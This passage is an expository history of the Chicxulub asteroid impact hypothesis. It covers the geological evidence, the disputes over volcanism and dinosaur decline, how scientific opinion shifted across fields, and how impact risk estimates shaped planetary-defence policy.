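The peak should also appear in rocks that formed on land. In 1981 Carl Orth and his colleagues found it in such rocks, in a core from New Mexico. Iridium rose about 300-fold at the same level as a sudden disturbance in the plant record. This ruled out the idea that a change in ocean chemistry had drawn the iridium out of seawater.

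In 1984 Bruce Bohor of the US Geological Survey and his colleagues reported that quartz grains in the boundary clay in Montana had sets of thin, parallel planes running through them. Geologists knew this "shocked quartz" from impact craters and nuclear test sites. Like the coesite at Meteor Crater, it forms at pressures far above those of a volcanic eruption. Researchers also found spherules, small beads of rock that had melted, flown through the air and hardened. The iridium showed that material had arrived from space, and the quartz and spherules showed that something had hit the ground.

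### The crater at Chicxulub

In 1980 nobody knew of a crater of the right age and size. The team expected it to be about 200 kilometres wide, and estimated a two-in-three chance that the asteroid had landed in the ocean. In that case the crater might no longer exist, because much of the Cretaceous sea floor has sunk into the Earth's interior.

Oil geophysicists had already noticed it. In the late 1970s Glen Penfield, surveying for Mexico's state oil company, saw a huge arc in magnetic readings taken off the coast of Yucatán. He and Antonio Camargo suggested at a meeting in 1981 that the arc was part of an impact crater, but few of the scientists searching for the crater heard about the suggestion. Drillers had brought up once-molten rock from the site decades earlier, and geologists had taken it for volcanic. In 1991 Alan Hildebrand, working with Penfield, Camargo and others, identified the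 structure as the missing crater, which lies buried near the town of Chicxulub.

A group of 41 scientists reviewed the evidence in *The Chicxulub Asteroid Impact and Mass Extinction at the Cretaceous-Paleogene Boundary* (Schulte, Alegret and colleagues, 2010). They counted more than 350 sites where geologists had found the boundary, and put the width of the Chicxulub crater at 180 to 200 kilometres.

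The debris thins with distance from Chicxulub. Within 500 kilometres of the crater it can be 80 metres thick or more, and beyond 5,000 kilometres it is a layer of clay 2 to 5 millimetres thick. The spherules and shocked grains also get smaller and scarcer. Some of the debris consists of limestone, dolomite and granite like the rocks under Yucatán, and its shocked zircon crystals are about 545 million years old, as are the granitic rocks beneath the crater. A second impact elsewhere would be very unlikely to reproduce all of this, and the Chicxulub impact itself is settled.

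### Did the asteroid arrive too early?

Gerta Keller, a geologist at Princeton, accepted that an asteroid had struck Chicxulub but argued that it hit about 300,000 years before the extinction. In north-eastern Mexico, thick beds of sandstone separate some of the spherules from the iridium layer, and she thought these beds had taken a long time to form. She also thought the impact had produced a thin clay layer that lies well below the boundary near the Brazos River in Texas. Inside the crater, half a metre of sediment above the shattered rock contained foraminifera from the end of the Cretaceous, which suggested that they had still been living there after the impact.

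Schulte and colleagues replied that waves and underwater landslides had dumped the Mexican sandstone very quickly. The sandstone contains no sign that animals had time to settle on the sea floor while it formed. The Texas clay has no spherules or shocked minerals and resembles volcanic ash. The sediment in the crater also contains foraminifera from much earlier in the Cretaceous, so water evidently washed old shells into it.

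Keller (2008) had already accused several of these critics of circular reasoning, saying that they placed the boundary at the spherule layer because they believed the impact had caused the extinction. The risk is real, since the boundary and the layer must coincide if geologists use one to define the other. But geologists can observe the loss of plankton separately, and at El Kef in Tunisia, the official reference site, it occurs at the base of the layer containing the impact debris. Sediments that record regular changes in the Earth's orbit also rule out a gap of 300,000 years between the impact and the extinction.

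The British geologist Andrew Kerr objected to the review in his *Letter to the Editor of Science from Dr Andrew Kerr*. He complained that the journal had not given supporters of volcanic or multiple causes an equal voice, and called the question "far-from-resolved". The number of authors on the review was not an argument against those supporters, and a single catastrophe was not the only explanation to consider.

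### The Deccan eruptions

Around the time of the impact, volcanoes in India were producing the Deccan Traps, enormous sheets of basalt that built up over roughly a million years. Researchers have proposed that eruptions on this scale caused most of the other mass extinctions, so volcanism is a plausible cause of this one too. Volcanic carbon dioxide can warm the climate for many thousands of years. Volcanic sulphur forms droplets that block sunlight and cool the Earth, but rain removes them within decades after an eruption ends.

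Schulte and colleagues answered mainly by comparing rates. They estimated that the impact released 100 to 500 billion tonnes of sulphur within minutes, while the Deccan volcanoes released 0.05 to 0.5 billion tonnes a year. Even at the highest rate, the volcanoes would have taken 200 years to match the lowest estimate for the impact. But eruptions come in bursts, so the volcanoes could have released sulphur much faster at times than a long-term average suggests. Geologists needed climate records detailed enough to show what happened just before the boundary.

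O'Connor, Jerrett and colleagues (2024), in *Terrestrial evidence for volcanogenic sulfate-driven cooling event*, obtained such a record from ancient peat in North Dakota and Colorado. Bacteria in peat change the fats in their membranes as the temperature changes, and these fats survive in the rock. They indicate that the air warmed by about 3°C over the last 100,000 years of the Cretaceous. About 30,000 years before the boundary, close to the estimated peak of the eruptions, it cooled by 2 to 5°C, but it had warmed again well before the extinction. In the North Dakota record, 15 of the 17 types of flowering plant that lived before the cold spell survived at least until the boundary.

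The match with the eruptions depends on how geologists date the lava. One team's dates show separate pulses, while another's suggest more continuous activity. The peat may also have made a shorter, more severe cold spell look longer and milder. Neither problem changes the finding that temperatures recovered before the extinction.

Fresh basalt changes the mix of osmium isotopes in seawater as it weathers, and deep-sea mud preserves a record of the change. In *Earth orbital rhythms links timing of Deccan trap volcanism phases*, Westerhold, Dallanave and colleagues (2025) found two such changes, 66.49 and 66.28 million years ago. The deep ocean warmed by 3 to 4°C around the second, then returned to its earlier temperature just before the boundary. The team also saw signs that sulphur-rich eruptions resumed about 70,000 years before the boundary and may have stressed ecosystems.

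The eruptions therefore changed the climate, but the largest changes these studies found were over before most of the species died. This is strong evidence against volcanism as the main cause. The eruptions could still have made some species more vulnerable to the impact, or affected how life recovered.

### What made the sky dark

Researchers have revised the original account of how the impact caused the extinction. Schulte and colleagues thought that fine rock dust alone could not have caused a catastrophic winter, and gave more weight to soot and to sulphur from the rocks under Yucatán. Rodiouchkina, Goderis and colleagues (2025) have since argued, in *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction*, that sulphur mattered less than Schulte and colleagues had thought.

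Darkness itself has held up better as an explanation. In *Darkness and body size shaped end-Cretaceous marine extinction patterns*, Ying, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) simulated a Cretaceous ocean containing 99 kinds of plankton that differed in size and how they fed. A kind died out when its total mass fell below that of a single individual. After the simulated impact, the sea surface cooled from 26°C to 12°C within three years, photosynthesis almost ceased, and 78 per cent of the kinds died out.

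Ying and colleagues then separated the effects of cold and darkness. When they let the ocean cool but kept light for photosynthesis at its normal level, most kinds survived outside the high latitudes. When they kept the water warm but dark, most of the extinctions still happened. Extra carbon dioxide had almost no effect.

The simulation also explains why deep-sea sediments show only a modest drop in plankton growth. Growth recovered within years of the light's return, but a thin slice of deep-sea mud often averages conditions over several thousand years. But the model leaves out the direct effect of acidic water on shells, which could have killed some species, and it does not cover life on land. It also eliminated every kind of foraminifera, although a few species survived in the real ocean.

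### The Signor–Lipps effect

Many palaeontologists objected that a sudden impact could not explain why species seemed to disappear one after another below the boundary. In 1982 Philip Signor and Jere Lipps pointed out that a sudden extinction would also produce this pattern, because the last known fossil of a species almost never comes from the last animal that lived. The rarer a species' fossils are, the larger the gap between its last known fossil and its extinction is likely to be.

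Suppose that 20 rare species all lived until the boundary, and that a collector has a 10 per cent chance of finding each one in any given metre of rock below it. The chance of missing a species in the top five metres is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. About 12 of the 20 would therefore seem to have died out early, because their last known fossils would lie at least five metres below the boundary. Common species would seem to last longer, so the whole group would appear to dwindle.

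The effect hardly matters for foraminifera, which are so plentiful at Gubbio that almost any fresh piece of Cretaceous limestone shows several under a hand lens. Ammonites are much scarcer. In the early 1980s Peter Ward found none in roughly the last ten metres of Cretaceous rock at Zumaya in Spain, but further searching on the same coast revealed them almost up to the boundary.

Signor and Lipps showed that an apparent decline in the fossil record is weak evidence against a sudden extinction. Some declines may still be real, because a group that was dwindling would leave much the same record as one that died out suddenly. Whether dinosaurs, whose fossils are rare, were already declining is still an open question.

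### Were the dinosaurs already in decline?

More than 8,000 fossils from North America, taken at face value, suggest that the number of dinosaur species peaked about 75 million years ago and then fell, as Katie Hunt reported for CNN in 2025. Chris Dean and his colleagues, who analysed these fossils, think the apparent decline reflects an incomplete fossil record. In Technology Networks' *Dinosaurs Decline Pre-Asteroid May Be Explained by Poor Fossil Record*, they explain that rising mountains and a retreating sea left fewer places where fossils from the last few million years of the Cretaceous could form and be found.

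Whether dinosaurs seem to have been declining before the end of the Cretaceous depends heavily on the method used. According to *The spatiotemporal distribution of Mesozoic dinosaur diversity* (2024), most studies that correct for uneven sampling find little evidence of a decline, while those that estimate how fast new species arose usually find one. *Mechanistic phylodynamic models do not provide conclusive evidence* (2024) reconstructed the dinosaurs' family tree but could not settle the question. Cosmos magazine notes that dinosaur eggs from China had pointed to a decline there over the last two million years of the Cretaceous.

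In October 2025 Andrew Flynn and his colleagues published new dates for dinosaurs from the San Juan Basin, where the magnetic record had seemed to conflict with the Alvarez team's account. Earlier researchers had put these rocks at around 70 million years old, according to Science News' *Dinosaurs were thriving before the asteroid hit, new analysis suggests*. Flynn's team found that the rocks had formed while the magnetic field was reversed, and that their youngest crystals were 66.38 million years old. The dinosaurs had therefore lived within the last 380,000 years of the Cretaceous, which resolved the conflict, as the Alvarez team had expected.

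They were also a different community from the well-known dinosaurs of Montana and the Dakotas. The largest of them, *Alamosaurus*, was a plant-eater more than 80 feet long that did not live in the cooler north (Black 2025, *New evidence reveals dinosaurs were thriving right up to the moment*). Flynn's team concluded from this variety that the dinosaurs were not in decline.

Manabu Sakamoto, a palaeontologist at the University of Reading, is not convinced. He and his colleagues argued in 2016 that dinosaurs had been losing species faster than new ones replaced them for tens of millions of years. He points out that New Mexico is in the same part of the world as the northern sites, so it reveals little about dinosaurs elsewhere. He also thinks the last new species were mostly variations on older ones. Even if he is right, a group that had declined for so long might have lasted millions of years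 more without the asteroid.

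## How expert opinion on the asteroid moved, field by field

Most scientists who studied the question accepted that an asteroid had struck the Earth well before they agreed that it had killed the dinosaurs. Five polls between 1984 and 2003 recorded parts of this change. Brysse (2003) collected the first four and added the fifth in *‘Off-Limits to No One’?*, a thesis on how vertebrate palaeontologists (who study fossil animals with backbones) received the impact hypothesis.

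| Poll | Who answered | Accepted an impact | Blamed it for the extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and Nitecki, 1984 | 627 earth scientists | 47.5% | 16.4% |
| Browne, 1985 | 118 of 300 people at a vertebrate palaeontology meeting | 47% | 4% (5 people) |
| Dodson, 1986 | 43 of 50 people at a dinosaur symposium | Not asked | Not asked; 4 chose sudden extinction, 38 gradual |
| Galvin, 1996 | 12 palaeontologists, among 72 of 159 people at meetings in Washington | All 12 | 6 |
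| Brysse, 2002–03 | 25 members of a vertebrate palaeontology email list | 23 | 5 as the only cause, 18 as one of several |

### What the polls measured

Antoni Hoffman and Matthew Nitecki polled American geophysicists, British and German palaeontologists, Polish and Soviet geoscientists, and subscribers to the journal *Paleobiology*. Besides those who blamed an impact for the extinction, 31.1 per cent accepted the impact but blamed something else, 20.7 per cent denied the impact, and 10 per cent denied that there had been a mass extinction. The rest chose none of these four answers. Brysse calculated these totals from the percentages that Hoffman and Nitecki had published for each group. Most of the American geophysicists blamed the impact, while the British palaeontologists and the journal's subscribers tended to accept the impact but blame something else.

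Malcolm Browne, a *New York Times* journalist, polled vertebrate palaeontologists about the dinosaurs in particular. They were as likely as the respondents to Hoffman and Nitecki's 1984 poll to accept that an impact had happened, but less likely to blame it for the extinction. Of the 56 who accepted the impact, 5 blamed it, compared with about a third of those who accepted it in the 1984 poll.

More than 60 per cent of the people at the meeting Browne polled did not respond. Brysse suspects that many did not want to reject the hypothesis publicly, especially to a reporter. If so, the poll understates their scepticism. It could also overstate scepticism, because people with strong objections may be keener to answer. Peter Dodson's poll is less open to either problem, since nearly everyone at his symposium voted, but he asked how fast the dinosaurs had died out, not why.

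The engineer Cyril Galvin got different results depending on how he worded the question. When he asked whether an impact had caused the dinosaurs' extinction, six of the twelve palaeontologists said yes, four said no and two gave more than one answer. When he asked them to choose between impact, volcanism and some other cause, only three chose impact and seven left the question blank. Many may have thought the impact was one cause among several, as did most of Brysse's respondents, who believed that gradual changes on Earth had come first and an impact had followed.

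Linda Hall Library's *Walter Alvarez* dates the turning point to 1991, when geologists identified the Chicxulub crater, and states that nearly everyone now accepts the impact theory of dinosaur extinction. But more than ten years after 1991, only a fifth of the vertebrate palaeontologists in Brysse's small survey considered the impact the sole cause.

### Different fields, different fossils

The historian William Glen interviewed participants in the dispute between 1984 and 1994. Glen (1994), in *Science observed*, attributed the cool early reception partly to unfamiliar evidence. Palaeontologists were used to judging fossils, but the Alvarez team presented measurements of rare metals.

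Glen found that most geochemists, planetary geologists and impact specialists, who knew this kind of evidence, were sympathetic to the whole hypothesis from the start. Among palaeontologists, opinion depended on which fossils they studied. Vertebrate specialists almost unanimously rejected the impact as the cause of the extinction. Specialists in microscopic fossils, especially plankton with chalky shells, mostly accepted it. Their fossils stop abruptly at the boundary, whereas the Signor–Lipps effect could make even a sudden loss of the dinosaurs look gradual.

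Experts did not always favour explanations from their own field. People outside volcanology proposed that eruptions had caused the extinction, and most volcanologists rejected the theory.

### Outsiders, insults and headlines

None of the four scientists who wrote the 1980 paper was a palaeontologist. By then people had proposed hundreds of causes for the dinosaurs' disappearance, many of them absurd, and vertebrate palaeontologists had learned to ignore such ideas until they went away. Earth scientists also remembered Lord Kelvin, the nineteenth-century physicist who calculated that the Earth was only 20 to 40 million years old. Geologists had deferred to him even though their rocks suggested a far longer history, and he was wrong, so earth scientists had some reason to be wary when another eminent physicist offered to solve one of their problems.

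Luis Alvarez made this worse. NCSE, an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution, quoted him as saying that palaeontologists were "not very good scientists" and "more like stamp collectors". In 1983 he wrote that physicists drop a theory instantly when shown evidence against it, and that he was finding that not every science worked this way. The palaeontologist Leigh Van Valen quoted the remark in *Catastrophes, expectations, and the evidence*, a 1984 review of papers on the hypothesis, and replied that Alvarez seemed to have no respect for the real contrary evidence. For example, Van Valen pointed out that recent sediments in the far South Pacific contain as much iridium as the peak at Gubbio.

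Some opponents also said their careers had suffered. Dewey McLean, who blamed the Indian volcanoes, told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that his opposition had put his university job at risk. He objected less to the idea of an asteroid than to the "hard attitude" of its supporters.

The press covered the dispute heavily. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, it reached the editorial pages of *The New York Times* twice and the cover of *Time*. The sociologist Elisabeth Clemens, whose father William was a leading opponent of the hypothesis, argued that the debate had grown out of a popular question, "What suddenly killed the dinosaurs?" The question assumes that they died suddenly, which was itself in dispute. *The Public Impact of Impacts*, a study of some 1,500 articles published between 1980 and 2008, found that public perceptions did not change at once but mainly between 1991 and 1995.

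### What the vertebrate palaeontologists argued

William Clemens worked at Berkeley, as did the Alvarez team, and met with them weekly in 1982 and 1983 to go over the evidence. His first objection was that their paper combined two hypotheses, that an asteroid had struck and that it had caused the extinction. Only about two-thirds of a page in the fourteen-page paper dealt with how the impact would have affected living things. He thought the only link between the two hypotheses was that the impact and the extinction seemed to have happened at the same time.

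Clemens doubted even that for the dinosaurs. He had spent most of his career on the Hell Creek rocks of Montana, where the highest dinosaur bones then known lay two to three metres below the iridium. Luis Alvarez called the gap statistically insignificant, using computer simulations that scattered fossils through the rock at random. J. David Archibald, a former student of Clemens, objected that real bones are not scattered at random, because rivers, burial conditions and the animals' habits affect where they end up. Both had a point, but more collecting supported Alvarez's conclusion. In 1991 a team led by Peter Sheehan reported that a systematic search had narrowed the gap to 60 centimetres.

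Clemens had a stronger argument about dating. In 1981 he and two colleagues pointed out that the extinctions on land and at sea could be matched in time only to within about 500,000 years, so they could have been either sudden or gradual. The next year he proposed calling an extinction catastrophic only if it took 100 years or less, his estimate of the longest dinosaur lifespan. That limit was too strict, as he partly admitted, because many effects of an impact would last longer.

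The other main objection was that too many species had survived for the disasters that supporters of the impact described. Archibald and Laurie Bryant estimated that about 53 per cent of vertebrate species at Hell Creek had survived. Acid rain should have been especially deadly in rivers and ponds, yet freshwater animals did best. Sheehan and David Fastovsky recalculated the figures without Archibald and Bryant's correction for rare species, and found that 90 per cent of freshwater species had survived but only 12 per cent of those on land. They argued that darkness would produce this pattern, because land animals depended on living plants, while many freshwater animals could feed on dead matter washed into the water. The survivors were therefore good evidence against severe acid rain but not against the impact as the cause.

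In 1996 Archibald proposed a full alternative in which a falling sea level drained the shallow seas and broke up the coastal plains where dinosaurs lived. By his count, this explained what happened to 11 of 12 groups of vertebrates, compared with 5 for impact and volcanism together. But he already knew the pattern when he developed the model, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

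### Whether uniformitarianism was the obstacle

Walter Alvarez described gradualism as "dogma" among geologists and palaeontologists, and Glen listed uniformitarianism among the likely reasons for the early scepticism. But in an interview with Glen, William Clemens denied that vertebrate palaeontologists routinely reject kinds of catastrophe that nobody has experienced in historic times. Brysse largely sides with Clemens, arguing that the doctrine had already weakened by 1980, which is why so many geologists were ready to blame it.

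The polls also support Clemens. Nearly half of Browne's respondents accepted the impact within five years but did not think it had killed the dinosaurs. Scientists who ruled out catastrophes on principle, or who resented Luis Alvarez too much to listen, would probably have denied the impact too.

A narrower belief, that extinction removes poorly adapted species, may have mattered more. Many palaeontologists held it, and they expected to find the dinosaurs in decline before the end. But an asteroid could kill well-adapted species by bad luck. Dale Russell, the only vertebrate palaeontologist to embrace the hypothesis immediately, had already concluded from his counts of Canadian fossils in the 1960s that dinosaurs were thriving until the end, and in the 1970s he had blamed a supernova for their extinction.

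### The choice of hypothesis and the standard of proof

Glen found that the explanation a scientist favoured was the best predictor of the standards they applied to the evidence for every explanation, and a better one than their field. Supporters of the impact explanation emphasised its successful predictions, such as that debris would be found around the world. Opponents emphasised how much the boundary layer varied from place to place, which they thought a single worldwide event could not explain.

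The Alvarezes, for example, treated two apparent coincidences differently. Luis refused to believe that the dinosaurs had happened to vanish just 20,000 years before the impact. Walter later wrote that he would have dismissed the match in timing between the Indian eruptions and the extinction as a coincidence if eruptions in Siberia had not also matched an earlier extinction. This difference is partly defensible, because eruptions that last a million years are much more likely than an impact to overlap with an extinction by chance. Brysse complains that Walter was treating the link between impact and extinction as already proven.

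Glen believed that scientists' commitment to a hypothesis shaped their standards for judging evidence, but the correlation alone does not establish this. Someone who thinks dinosaur bones are too rare to reveal a decline has good reason both to discount them and to favour the impact hypothesis. More worryingly, Glen also observed that scientists regularly relied on outdated data or left out contrary evidence, and that even poorly informed ones usually took a side. Yet the opponents' search for weaknesses also led researchers to develop more precise methods.

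### The Snowbird conferences and the blind tests

Three large conferences, known as the Snowbird conferences, brought the fields together. The first two took place at Snowbird, a Utah ski resort, in 1981 and 1988, and the third in Houston in 1994. At the first, Brian Toon of NASA calculated that the dust would have blocked sunlight for months, not years. The Alvarez team adopted the shorter figure. Palaeontologists were relieved, because years of darkness should have killed far more species than the fossils showed.

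The conferences were a poor guide to opinion across the fields. Only 2 of the 58 papers in the second volume, and 2 of the 39 in the third, dealt with vertebrate fossils. In 1996 the sceptics Norman MacLeod and Gerta Keller published a volume of 19 papers from a rival session, only one of which attributed the extinction to the impact alone. Someone who read only one side's volumes could easily have mistaken that side's view for the consensus.

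Participants at the 1988 conference proposed blind tests for two disputes in which researchers had obtained different results from the same rocks. The test for the dispute over how iridium was distributed at Gubbio, which Ginsburg described in *Results of Blind Tests to Resolve Controversies*, settled the matter. The organisers selected 16 samples, including some from other places as controls, ground them up, and sent portions to six laboratories without saying where each came from.

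The other test looked at how foraminifera disappeared at El Kef in Tunisia. The two main opponents supervised the collecting together, and four specialists then examined the samples blind. For this test, Ginsburg promised only to report "the status of the controversy". A blind test was less useful for this question because it cannot show whether water washed older shells into the sediment, though it can keep specialists from identifying species just because they expect them.

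### Whether science advanced by funerals

Many scientists probably changed their minds about the impact. According to a saying derived from the physicist Max Planck, science advances one funeral at a time, because opponents of a new idea die rather than change their minds, but a rough calculation suggests that this cannot explain how palaeontologists came to accept the impact. If a career lasts 40 years, about 27 per cent of a profession is replaced in the 11 years between Browne's poll and Galvin's. Even if everyone who left was a sceptic and every newcomer a believer, acceptance would have risen only from 47 to about 75 per cent. At that level, the chance that all twelve of Galvin's palaeontologists would accept the impact is about 3 per cent. However, the two samples were small and different.

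Newcomers replacing older scientists could explain more of the change in opinion about what caused the extinction. The share naming the impact as the only or main cause rose from 4 per cent in 1985 to 20 per cent in Brysse's survey, slowly enough that newcomers could account for the whole rise. Brysse found more support for the impact among palaeontologists still in training than among those with doctorates, but warned that 25 people were too few for a firm conclusion.

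Age did not reliably predict individual opinions. Luis Alvarez was in his late sixties when he proposed the hypothesis. Russell, who embraced it, was only five years younger than the skeptical Clemens, and both had studied at Berkeley. Archibald, a student of Clemens, belonged to a younger generation but shared his teacher's doubts.

### Cultural readiness

In 1956 the biologist Max de Laubenfels suggested in the *Journal of Paleontology* that heat from a huge meteorite had killed the dinosaurs. He based this on the 1908 explosion over Tunguska in Siberia, which had flattened and burned a vast area of forest. Scientists ignored him. De Laubenfels thought Americans would have taken the danger more seriously if the explosion had happened in the United States.

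T. J. Perkins, a graduate student at the University of Utah, attributes the different reception in 1980 to "cultural readiness". Drawing on Fastovsky and the historian David Sepkoski, he argues that the Cuban missile crisis and the later fear of nuclear war made sudden destruction easier for everyone to imagine, including scientists. He claims only that this made the idea of an impact worth considering, not that it was evidence for one.

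That modest claim is plausible but hard to test, because the evidence had changed along with the culture. De Laubenfels had no evidence from iridium or shocked quartz, and no way to date an impact to the end of the Cretaceous. A partial test comes from 1970, eight years after the Cuban missile crisis, when the palaeontologist Digby McLaren proposed that an impact had caused an earlier mass extinction. His colleagues also found the idea unthinkable. He too lacked physical evidence, so fear of nuclear war was evidently not enough on its own to make scientists take an impact theory seriously. That fear also cannot explain why the fields disagreed after 1980, since specialists in plankton and specialists in dinosaurs had lived through the same Cold War.

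## How past impacts became a future risk that governments manage

The Chicxulub crater showed that an asteroid had once devastated life on Earth. To estimate how likely another large impact is, astronomers needed to know how often objects of each size strike. They have worked this out from craters on the Moon and from telescope counts of asteroids that pass near Earth.

### How often asteroids strike

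The Moon keeps its craters because it has no weather to wear them away. Laboratories could measure the ages of the rocks that Apollo astronauts brought back, so scientists could divide the number of craters on a surface by its age. To turn this into a rate of impacts, they also needed to know how large a crater an object of a given size makes.

The telescope method starts with the asteroids that surveys have found, corrects for those they have missed, and multiplies the total by each asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of the near-Earth population, estimates that about 830 objects are wider than one kilometre. Each has roughly a 0.2% chance of hitting the Earth in a million years, which gives about 1.7 impacts per million years. The full calculation gives an average interval of about 640,000 years. About 20,000 objects are wider than 140 metres, large enough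 to devastate a region, and one hits roughly every 20,000 years.

Scientists can check the two methods against each other. *The steady state population of Earth's minimoons of lunar provenance* (2025) compares a telescope-based rate of 1.54 kilometre-sized impacts per million years on the Earth with a crater-based rate of 0.13 on the Moon. The Earth's rate is about 12 times the Moon's. The Earth is about 13 times larger as a target, its stronger gravity also pulls in objects that would otherwise miss, and *NEOMOD 3* assumes that it is hit 20 times as often as the Moon. On that assumption, the two methods disagree by a factor of about 1.7, which is close for methods with so little in common.

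Estimates of how often objects over 140 metres hit the Earth have changed little since the 1950s. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, list one from 1958 of 46 impacts per million years and one from 2021 of 40. Their own figure is about 90, but only three of their five million simulated asteroids hit the Earth, so one more or one fewer hit would have changed it by a third. Estimates for larger objects have changed more. The astronomer Clark Chapman (1998), in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, expected a kilometre-sized object to hit every 100,000 years, about six times the rate in *NEOMOD 3*.

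### From a rate to a hazard

If impacts happen at random at an average rate r, the chance of at least one in t years is:

P = 1 − e^(−rt)

When the chance of an impact is small, it is almost exactly r × t, the yearly rate times the number of years. For objects over one kilometre, the chance in the next century is 100 ÷ 640,000, or about 1 in 6,400. For objects over 140 metres, it is about 1 in 200. An asteroid as large as the one that made the Chicxulub crater strikes about once in 100 million years, so the chance in the next century is about 1 in a million.

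To compare impacts with other dangers, researchers multiply the rate by the number of people an impact would kill. *Impact lethality and risks in today's world* takes 1.5 kilometres as the size that would threaten civilisation and supposes that such an impact might kill a quarter of humanity. Interpolating between the rates in *NEOMOD 3* for one and five kilometres gives about 0.6 such impacts per million years. A quarter of today's population is about 2 billion people, so the calculation is:

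0.6 ÷ 1,000,000 × 2,000,000,000 = 1,200 deaths a year

This is an average over millions of years, and in nearly all of them nobody would die from an impact. Its least certain input is the assumption that an impact would kill a quarter of humanity. According to *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts*, a chapter of a 1992 NASA report, astronomers knew the number of dangerous objects to within a factor of two but understood the environmental consequences much less well. If an impact killed a tenth of humanity instead, the average would fall to about 500 deaths a year.

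Astronomers can also reduce the average death toll without deflecting anything. Once they know an asteroid's orbit precisely enough, they can usually tell whether it will hit the Earth in the next century. If they find 90 per cent of the large asteroids and none is on course to hit, the expected toll for that century falls from 1,200 deaths a year to about 120, because the remaining risk comes mainly from the asteroids they haven't found.

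### Snowmass and Spaceguard

In the late 1960s a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned how to stop an asteroid on a collision course with Earth, but nothing came of it. NASA took up the subject in July 1981 with a workshop at Snowmass, Colorado. Eugene Shoemaker, who had mapped Meteor Crater, chaired it. Frank Asaro of the Alvarez team attended, but Chapman, who was also there, found no evidence that the team's hypothesis had prompted the meeting. NASA's outside advisers had proposed the subject a year earlier, when astronomers were already finding more asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit.

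Some workshop participants put the chance that an impact would destroy civilisation at about 1 in 100,000 a year. Chapman and Morrison, in *Risk to Civilization*, called this estimate extremely uncertain, but complained that a risk of this size had gone "almost undiscussed and undebated". One reason was that the workshop never published its report. George Wetherill, a participant, had worried that proposing nuclear weapons against asteroids would make the Cold War more dangerous, and some people later suspected NASA of holding the report back. Chapman interviewed those involved and concluded that it went unpublished mainly because Shoemaker had taken on too much work and never finished the report.

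Scientists who studied ancient impacts did not always welcome talk of future ones. Chapman and his colleague David Morrison offered the 1988 Snowbird conference a paper on the modern impact hazard. The organisers at first rejected it, partly because they feared it would distort discussion of the K–Pg boundary, but eventually allowed a poster.

Congress was more receptive. In 1990, the House science committee, at the request of Representative George Brown, directed NASA to hold two workshops, the first on finding dangerous asteroids and the second on stopping them. The first produced NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey* in 1992. *The Spaceguard Survey* proposed six telescopes, which would cost $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. Over 25 years, they would find 90 per cent of the Earth-crossing asteroids wider than a kilometre. NASA estimated that a nearly complete census would take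 several centuries at the existing pace. The telescopes would offer much less protection against comets from the outer Solar System, which might appear with little warning.

### Whose interests the programme served

The second workshop met in January 1992 at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The physicist Edward Teller took part, along with his colleague Lowell Wood. Teller was a prominent supporter of the Strategic Defense Initiative, a US programme to shoot down nuclear missiles. Wood had argued that very small asteroids were a great danger. The technology for destroying them would have closely resembled missile defence, which was losing its purpose as the Cold War ended. Teller also wanted to practise deflecting an asteroid with a bomb.

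The organisers kept reporters out, which made the press more suspicious. Commentators accused the weapons scientists of looking for a new enemy and the astronomers of wanting new telescopes. Felicity Mellor later developed the criticism in *Colliding Worlds* (2007), arguing that asteroid research had helped to legitimise war in space. Carl Sagan, an astronomer who took the impact hazard seriously, objected that anyone who could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

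The critics were right that the weapons laboratories had an interest in the subject, and Wood's analysis showed how that interest could distort it. But astronomers at Los Alamos immediately objected that the objects Wood feared burn up in the atmosphere, and Chapman had his name taken off the workshop's report. The astronomers also gained little money. In the late 1990s NASA spent less than $2 million a year on searches, and many planetary scientists resented even that as a diversion from basic research. More importantly, scientists had published similar impact rates in the 1950s, long before missile defence or Spaceguard gave anyone a reason to exaggerate them.

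The military was still involved in mid-1998, when an Air Force-supported programme was finding more than half of all newly discovered near-Earth objects. But looking for these objects does not require weapons, so governments could accept the case for surveys without settling how to respond to a threatening asteroid.

### What Shoemaker–Levy 9 added

The suspicion came on top of ridicule, which people in the field called the "giggle factor". When Vice President Dan Quayle expressed concern about impacts, columnists mocked him. NASA printed few copies of the two workshop reports and did not announce them. In a poll in early 1993, only a quarter of Americans had heard of the hazard.

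That year Carolyn and Eugene Shoemaker and David Levy discovered a comet in orbit around Jupiter. It had broken into pieces, which astronomers calculated would strike the planet in July 1994. Astronomers around the world had telescopes ready. The impacts left dark spots as large as the Earth, which people could see through small telescopes or in pictures on the new World Wide Web.

Craters were already evidence that large impacts happen, but only for people who accepted a chain of reasoning about rocks. Millions of people then watched Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter, on a date that astronomers had announced beforehand. Jupiter is hit at least a thousand times as often as the Earth, so the collision revealed little about how often the Earth is hit, and specialists had almost no reason to change their estimates. It was much stronger evidence for people who had thought of impacts as prehistoric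 or imaginary, because it showed them that large impacts still happen.

Congress asked NASA for a new survey plan before the last fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 had struck Jupiter. Shoemaker's committee reported in 1995 that a ten-year programme costing about $60 million could find two-thirds of the threatening objects. NASA sent the plan to Congress but recommended against starting it, citing its budget, and Congress held no hearings.

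Interest revived in March 1998, when astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028 and withdrew the warning the next day. At a hearing in May, members of both parties criticised NASA for neglecting the subject. Two popular films about impacts came out that summer. NASA adopted the goal of finding 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre within ten years, and said in 2011 that it had done so.

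The comet therefore did much to make the subject respectable, but creating a programme also took persistent allies in Congress, a false alarm and a comparatively cheap plan. In 2013, an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured more than a thousand people, mostly with broken glass. Green reports in *Planetary Defense*, a study of the law on the subject, that an unprecedented rise in political will followed.

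### Smaller asteroids and a deflection test

In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. NASA fell far short of that target. Nugent and colleagues cite estimates that surveys have found between 38 and 55 per cent of these objects. As of 2025, NASA expected to launch NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that can detect dark asteroids by their heat, no earlier than September 2027.

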